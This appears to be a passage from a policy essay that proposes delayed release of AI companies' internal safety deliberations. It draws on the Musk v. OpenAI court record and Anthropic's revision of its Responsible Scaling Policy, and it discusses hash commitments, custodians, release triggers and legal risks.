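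Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in October 2025, and the transcript became public about a month later. He described a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before Altman's dismissal, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. In January 2026, the court unsealed private notes from 2017 in which Brockman worried about the morality of converting the nonprofit without Musk.

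| Record | Written | Became public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's email on openness | January 2016 | March 2024 | 8 years 2 months |
| Sutskever's email on control | September 2017 | November 2024 | 7 years 2 months |
| Brockman's private notes | 2017 | January 2026 | More than 8 years |
| Sutskever's memo, as described in his deposition | Autumn 2023 | About November 2025 | About 2 years |

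Three of these lags are close to the Bank of England's eight years only by coincidence. The lags depended on when Musk chose to sue and what each side wanted to prove. If he had not sued, most of this material would probably still be private.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, about 29 months after Altman's dismissal. Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about testimony from former colleagues. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had described him as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Altman said he had not seen the testimony. When a lawyer asked whether he was an honest person, he answered "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes.

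On 18 May the jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal and complained that nobody had ruled on the substance, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. After three weeks of trial, the public had many more documents but no finding on whether they showed wrongdoing.

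Time limits on lawsuits also matter for delayed release. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. If those periods started when a company made a decision, a record opened after five years would come too late for either claim. Musk argued that he had not understood what OpenAI was becoming until 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. If the period starts only when a plaintiff could reasonably have known, a sealed record might expose a company to lawsuits for longer, which would give its lawyers a reason to advise against keeping one.

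### Extracts chosen to win a case

Fed staff publish a whole year of transcripts whether or not they help anyone's argument. In the OpenAI case, lawyers on each side searched a large collection of documents for passages that would help them win. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting Brockman's notes selectively and published longer extracts. This is an advantage of litigation, since an opponent has the motive and some of the material to correct a misleading quotation. But neither side had a reason to publish passages that embarrassed them both or that were of no interest to either.

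Safety reasoning became public only where it was useful to somebody. The email on openness helped OpenAI explain why it had begun publishing less of its research, and the email on control was relevant to who had wanted to run the company. Musk's claims were about charitable purpose and money, so his lawyers had no need to show how OpenAI chose a threshold for dangerous capabilities or why it changed a test, unless the episode also made Altman look dishonest. A reader of the court file could therefore learn a lot about the founders' ambitions but little about how the company made its safety rules.

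The people who wrote these documents were also not told in advance when outsiders would read them. Governor Lindsey's 1993 objection applies more strongly to Brockman, whose notes were not a company record. Under a disclosure rule set in advance, he would have known which documents would be released and could have kept his personal notes private.

### Records that nobody wrote for the public

Such documents may be valuable because the people who wrote them had no notice that they would be released. Brockman wrote his notes for himself, so he had little reason to make them sound better than his thoughts. The FOMC's transcripts from before 1993 have the same advantage. On this view, disclosure compelled by a court gets closer to the truth than scheduled release can.

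Disclosure through lawsuits works best the first time, because executives who have seen a rival's lawyers quote private notes will be more careful about keeping any. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he sent his memo to the directors in a form that would disappear, because he was afraid it would leak. If everyone at a company wrote that way, lawyers would find very little.

Private documents can also be written for an audience. Sutskever wrote his memo to persuade directors who were considering whether to dismiss Altman. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The memo is probably a candid statement of what he believed, but it gives only one side. A transcript of the directors' discussion would have shown whether anyone asked for the other side.

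The testimony is weaker evidence of the original discussion than the memo or the notes. Witnesses were recalling events from two or more years earlier, with lawyers in the room, and some had a lot to lose. Cross-examination can expose a bad memory or a lie, but it can't recover an objection that everyone has forgotten.

A court can compel a company to hand over only records it still has. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant documents once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Until then, it can usually delete messages on a routine schedule, unless another law requires it to keep them.

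## How a delayed-release rule for AI safety decisions could work

No AI developer, legislator or researcher appears to have proposed that companies publish the deliberations behind their safety decisions after a fixed delay. Under existing proposals, developers would mostly disclose facts about their models and their finished reasoning. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose information about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models they use only internally, partly to the public and partly in private reports to regulators. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) discusses when developers should report, but mainly for information such as test results, incidents and safeguards.

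The nearest precedent is the suggestion in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI labs store findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A lab that did this could show years later what it had known and when. However, research findings are a different kind of record from an argument over a safety rule.

OpenAI has promised to document the decisions and reasoning of its internal safety advisory group, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, but the passage gives no date for publishing the rest. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) called for laws requiring developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents. In November its chief executive outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He lists risk assessments, testing and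 auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the pace of development, none of which is a duty to keep or publish deliberations.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February 2026 the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to stop. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

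Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, but it no longer promises to stop in others. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong one.

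Anthropic (2026) published three reasons the same day. First, the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible" in a report.

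Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a longer personal account in a post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He did not think the weak prospects for regulation were a recent discovery, and he saw the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an unnamed executive emphasized a different reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

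These reasons could all be sincere, but they lead to different predictions. If Anthropic dropped the old pledge because it was badly designed, it might adopt a better one. If its rivals were the reason, it is unlikely to restore the pledge until they slow down. Outsiders can't tell from the published reasons which ones persuaded the people who approved the change.

### What the drafts would add

The policy's changelog says little about version 3.0. The entry is two sentences long, one of which refers readers to the announcement, whereas the entry for version 2.0 explains eleven changes. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text and record how it differs from the old one, but it does not have to publish drafts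 or objections.

The table compares what Anthropic and Karnofsky disclosed with what an internal record might contain.

| Disclosed on 24 February 2026 | What only the internal record could show |
|---|---|
| Models had approached capability thresholds without clearly crossing them | Whether any colleague thought that a model had crossed one, and how the argument ended |
| The political climate had become less favourable to regulation | When the company reached that view and how much it affected the decision |
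| One company could not meet the highest requirements alone | Estimates of the cost and delay, and whether anyone proposed a shorter or partial pause |
| Karnofsky rejected waiting, using an existing escape clause, or adding new reports while keeping the pledge | Who supported those options, and what the directors and trustees asked about them |

Karnofsky disclosed more than companies usually do. He explained why he opposed keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, which would have let it continue rather than pause if less careful rivals were racing ahead. He thought staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and he doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anybody. He also mentioned "a fair amount of discussion" inside the company about whether the new goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause.

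But nearly everything disclosed about the rejected options comes from him, and he argued against them. He seems to describe the objections fairly, and then he answers each one. A colleague who lost the argument might have put the case for waiting differently, or raised a point that he thought too minor to mention.

A record would be most useful for checking Karnofsky's account of how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain higher thresholds, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders have only his word for it. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold for automating AI research, and admitted that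 such assessments were more subjective than it would like. Minutes of that discussion would show whether everyone agreed.

People also disagree about what the old pledge meant. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and could not recall coming across such promises. The drafting record from 2023 could show whether the people who wrote the pledge expected to keep it if rivals did not, but it would not settle what employees told outsiders in private.

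### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration based on version 3.0, and no study directly supports the intervals chosen. It would apply whenever a developer adds, weakens or removes a threshold, a test or a required safeguard.

| Step | Date for version 3.0 | What the public learns | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reasons and a hash commitment | 24 February 2026 | Why the company says it acted, and that a sealed file exists | The file |
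| Unattributed minutes | February 2027 | Rejected options, objections and the evidence that people cited | Who held each view |
| Named records | February 2031 | Drafts, memos and comments, with names | Hazardous detail and personal matters |
| Hazardous technical detail | Review in February 2031, then every five years | What kind of material is missing and why | The material itself, until a review clears it |

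The company would close the file on the day the change takes effect, so nobody could change the file afterwards. For version 3.0, the file would hold the drafts that circulated, the written objections and replies, the private comments Karnofsky received on previews, and the papers sent to the board and the trust.

Some items are harder to classify. Karnofsky has an unpublished document on the circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right. It should go in the file if he circulated it to colleagues who were deciding whether to keep the pledge, but not if he wrote it for himself, like Greg Brockman's notes at OpenAI. Staff need to know which documents the rule covers before they start writing.

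Conversations with AI models raise a newer version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". If employees test their arguments on a model before showing them to a colleague, those exchanges will contain some of the deliberation. Including every exchange in the record would discourage people from thinking aloud, so the illustrative rule covers only those that someone cites or attaches to a memo.

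The first step establishes a record before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, though it gives the public little more than it already gets. In February 2027, outsiders could learn from the unattributed minutes whether anyone had proposed a shorter pause, without the proposer's name being disclosed to recruiters or rivals. Releasing the names four years later would let readers compare what people said in private with what they told the public. If the newcomers at the Federal Reserve are typical, the prospect of being named would also give people a reason to prepare.

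Anthropic has some experience of how expecting to publish can influence decisions. In 2025 it published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later proposed changing those safeguards, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one participant's impression, and it concerns final explanations that the company would soon publish, not delayed records of its deliberations. It is still the most direct evidence of a discipline effect inside an AI company.

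### What the hash proves

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. One widely used method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a comma in the document produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. The company publishes the code on the first day. When the file opens, anyone can run the same method on it and check whether the two codes match.

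A simple version of this would fail in several ways. One is that an outsider could guess the contents of a short document. If the sealed page records how five directors voted, there are only 32 possible combinations, and an outsider who knows the page's format could compute the code for each until one matches. The company therefore needs to add a long random string to each document before computing the code, and store the string with the document.

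A single code for the whole file also makes redaction difficult, because removing one dangerous paragraph changes the code and readers can no longer check the rest. The company can instead compute a code for each paragraph, then a final code from the full list of paragraph codes. It publishes the final code on the first day and the list when the file opens. Readers can then check each paragraph they receive and see exactly where something is missing.

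A company could also publish codes for two files, one accurate and one flattering, and later release only the flattering one. To prevent this, a single public register should contain one numbered code for each decision.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file was complete, because a manager could have left out an email before anyone computed the hash. A hash also doesn't preserve the document, so someone outside the company has to hold a copy.

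### The custodian

A custodian could follow the rules that Version 3.0 sets for outside reviewers. Anthropic's reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review cannot be relatives or partners of anyone who works there. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. The reviewers must say whether the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much, without revealing what is missing.

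Anthropic has found such reviewers hard to recruit. According to Karnofsky, many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing. He also doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

A custodian has an easier job in one respect, because it doesn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous. A university archive could store the file, check it against a list of required documents and publish it on the right date. It would need technical advice only about hazardous passages. The company could propose redactions, but the custodian should decide on them, using a closed list of grounds. Version 3.0 lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but Anthropic says the grounds are "not limited to" these. If the rule for sealed files included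 that phrase, a company could withhold anything it found embarrassing.

Thieves might also target the file. The company could encrypt it and split the key into three shares, any two of which would open the file. If the company, the archive and a regulator each held one share, the company couldn't block release by refusing to cooperate, and the archive couldn't leak the contents on its own. But the archive and the regulator could together open the file early, and staff will write candidly only if they trust both not to do so. Giving the company a veto would remove that worry, but the company could then block release even after the set date.

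### Five years is fifteen doublings

Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling about every four months. Systems that start with one-hour tasks would reach eight-hour tasks after one year and 32,768-hour tasks, or about sixteen years of full-time work, after five. We can't rely on the trend lasting that long, but even if progress were much slower, a five-year-old safety debate would be about systems that few people still use.

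Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A record released on the Fed's schedule would arrive much later than that.

The policy also changes quickly. The table shows when the records behind each version would have opened, using dates from Anthropic's (2026) version log and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

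| Version | In effect from | Opens after one year | Newer versions by then | Opens after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | September 2024 | None | September 2028 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | October 2025 | 2 | October 2029 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | March 2026 | 2 | March 2030 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 3 | May 2030 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | February 2027 | At least 4 | February 2031 |

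Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth amendment to Anthropic's new policy in 134 days. Some of the changes were clarifications, but version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Even a one-year delay would have been too long for people who wanted to comment on that change.

The older versions are a better argument for a short lag. With a one-year lag, the records of the debate behind the original pledge would have been released in September 2024, about seventeen months before Anthropic dropped it. Employees and critics could have learned whether its drafters considered it binding, and argued about that while the pledge was still in force. With a five-year lag, they would learn this in 2028, too late to affect the decision.

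The arguments in a file also stay useful longer than the test results. A threshold written for a 2026 model may be irrelevant in 2031, but companies will probably still be deciding how much to risk while their rivals move ahead. A reader who could see how Anthropic weighed that tradeoff in 2025 might better predict its next decision, much as Kevin Warsh's old transcripts became useful again when he returned to the Fed. People other than historians would therefore want the file in 2031, though regulators could not wait for it before writing rules.

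After a one-year lag, most of the people in the record would probably still be in their jobs. If they discounted the future by 10 percent a year, the rate used for the central banks, they would give their reputation a year from now 90 percent of the weight they give it today. An employee who wrote that a model had crossed a threshold would still be working for the managers who had disagreed. The first release would therefore leave out names.

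### Opening the file after an event

The lag could also depend on an event. For example, a file might open when the company retires the model it concerns. By then the public can no longer use the model that the safeguards in the file protected, and outsiders know how the model behaved. But a policy such as version 3.0 covers many models, so no single retirement date would apply to its file. The company also chooses when to retire a model, and could keep a file closed by keeping the model available to a few customers.

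A later amendment is a more useful trigger, because people want to know why a company adopted a rule when the company proposes to change that rule. But with this trigger, the file on version 3.0 would have opened after 37 days, when Anthropic issued version 3.1 to clarify some wording. If only changes to a threshold counted, the file would have opened after 91 days, with version 3.3. Staff would have had almost no protection and a new reason to oppose sensible amendments. Karnofsky already thinks the company found it too hard to revise the old policy.

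A partial release would avoid some of this. When a developer proposes to weaken or remove a safeguard, the custodian could let the board and any embedded evaluators read the minutes of the earlier debate. Before the company made the change, they would learn why it had adopted the safeguard. The public would still wait for the fixed date. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, so such readers may already exist.

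A serious incident is the strongest reason to open a file early, but it is also when release could do the most harm to the people named in it. If a model helped someone to kill dozens of people, investigators would need to know whether anyone had warned of it. The trigger could be an incident that developers must report under California's SB 53. Investigators should read the file before the public does, because newspapers would otherwise pick out one worried email from hundreds of routine ones. Since an incident could open the file early, nobody can promise staff a fixed release date. Like British officials since 2005, staff would know only the latest date on which their words could come out.

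### Lawsuits, secrets and small teams

Company lawyers would probably oppose the rule because a court can order the company or its custodian to hand over a sealed file before the release date. The delay would therefore protect employees from curious readers but not from an opponent in a lawsuit. Defenders of the rule can reply that most of the emails and drafts would exist anyway, as the OpenAI litigation showed. That only partly answers the objection, because an indexed file of employees' objections is much more useful to an opponent than the same objections scattered among thousands of messages.

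Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that dropping the pledge in version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. A 2023 memo describing the pledge as unbreakable would strengthen that accusation, whether or not anyone could sue over it, while a memo explaining that the company would reconsider if rivals raced ahead would help Anthropic. A company therefore has less to fear from a record if it expects the record to contain the second kind of memo rather than the first.

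The fast pace of AI makes old records less useful, but it also makes old trade secrets less valuable, so they are less of an obstacle to release than they seem. After fifteen doublings, a rival would gain little from learning how a company trained its 2026 model. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could be as harmful in 2031 as it is now, so the rule handles such information separately. Descriptions of weaknesses in safeguards that the company still uses should also stay closed.

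Leaving names out of the minutes doesn't make the members of a small group anonymous. Suppose six people debate a change and the minutes record that one of them objected. An outsider has a one-in-six chance of guessing who it was. If two of the six have publicly defended the change, the chance rises to one in four. If the objection also depends on knowledge of laboratory biology, and only one of the remaining four is a biologist, the outsider can identify the objector.

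Whoever writes the minutes can reduce this danger by combining several meetings, grouping arguments by subject and leaving out details that only one person would know. They can also describe an objection without saying how many people made it. Each of these steps makes the minutes vaguer, and at a very small company the minutes might not be worth publishing before the named records. The honest course would then be to leave the one-year release out of the rule, and the company would have to say so on the first day.

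Colleagues can also settle the matter on a call and write down only the result, as the governors do in the model of pre-meetings. No rule prevents that, but a company can make the written record harder to avoid by requiring each person to write a short note before approving a change, giving the strongest objection they have heard and why it did not persuade them. The notes would go into the file with their authors' names. After a few years, the notes might become as formulaic as the prepared speeches at the Fed. Karnofsky warns that when people find a safety requirement unreasonable, they may follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

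The deliberation file should stay separate from any logs the company searches for security threats, and managers should have no right to search it. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. The same technology would probably work for conversations about policy, but an employee who knows that the system also looks for disloyal insiders is unlikely to use it to speculate about whether the company is behaving recklessly.

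### When a company changes its mind

The illustrative rule requires a company to keep a promise for at least five years, and AI companies have withdrawn disclosure promises before. From its founding, OpenAI told the US tax authorities that anyone could inspect its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked to see them, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*.

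Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's framework, and Karnofsky points out that version 3.0 took about a year of effort. Zvi still concludes that the new policy rests on trust, because the company can rewrite it at any time. A delayed-release rule inside such a policy would have the same weakness, and the company would be most tempted to repeal it just before an embarrassing file was due for release.

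Karnofsky's main argument against binding commitments applies less to a delayed-release rule. He thinks Anthropic promised safeguards in 2023 without knowing what the world would look like when they came due, and that a rigid promise can force a company to do something that no longer helps. A promise to release records does not commit the company to any safeguard or pause, and the company can still revise its policy as often as it likes. The promise's downsides are also fairly predictable, apart from the lawsuits.

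A voluntary promise works well enough for the early steps. A company can publish its reasons, post a hash and start a file without anybody's permission, and outsiders can see at once whether it has done so. Anthropic already does something similar with its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed, and records what happened to them. If a company later cancelled the release of its deliberations, the published hashes would remain as evidence that sealed files existed.

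A contract with the custodian would protect the later steps. It should give the custodian its own copy of the files and the right to publish them, and the company should pay for storage in advance, since a bankrupt company may have neither the money nor the staff to send the files. The company and the custodian could still agree to cancel the contract, so cancellation could require the consent of a third party, such as a trust, whose only duty is to ensure the files are released.

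Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The first to sign risks looking like the only company with doubts, because its internal arguments would appear in the press while its rivals' stayed private. Amodei believes that competition for staff pushes companies to copy each other's responsible practices, and says that rivals have shown interest in a practice after a few recruits cited it as their reason for joining Anthropic. The same competition might spread delayed release, though candidates who favor an honest record may not want to be named in it.

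A statute could impose the rule on every large developer at once, punish a company that destroyed its file, and authorize the custodian to check for missing documents. Unlike a private agreement, it could also stop opponents in ordinary lawsuits from using the file before its release date. However, people harmed by a model might then lose evidence they needed. An exception for serious incidents would reduce that loss, but it would also reduce the candor that the protection was meant to encourage.

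Legislators could extend the existing five-year retention duty in SB 53 and New York's final act to cover the drafts and objections behind each change, and state who opens those records when the five years end.
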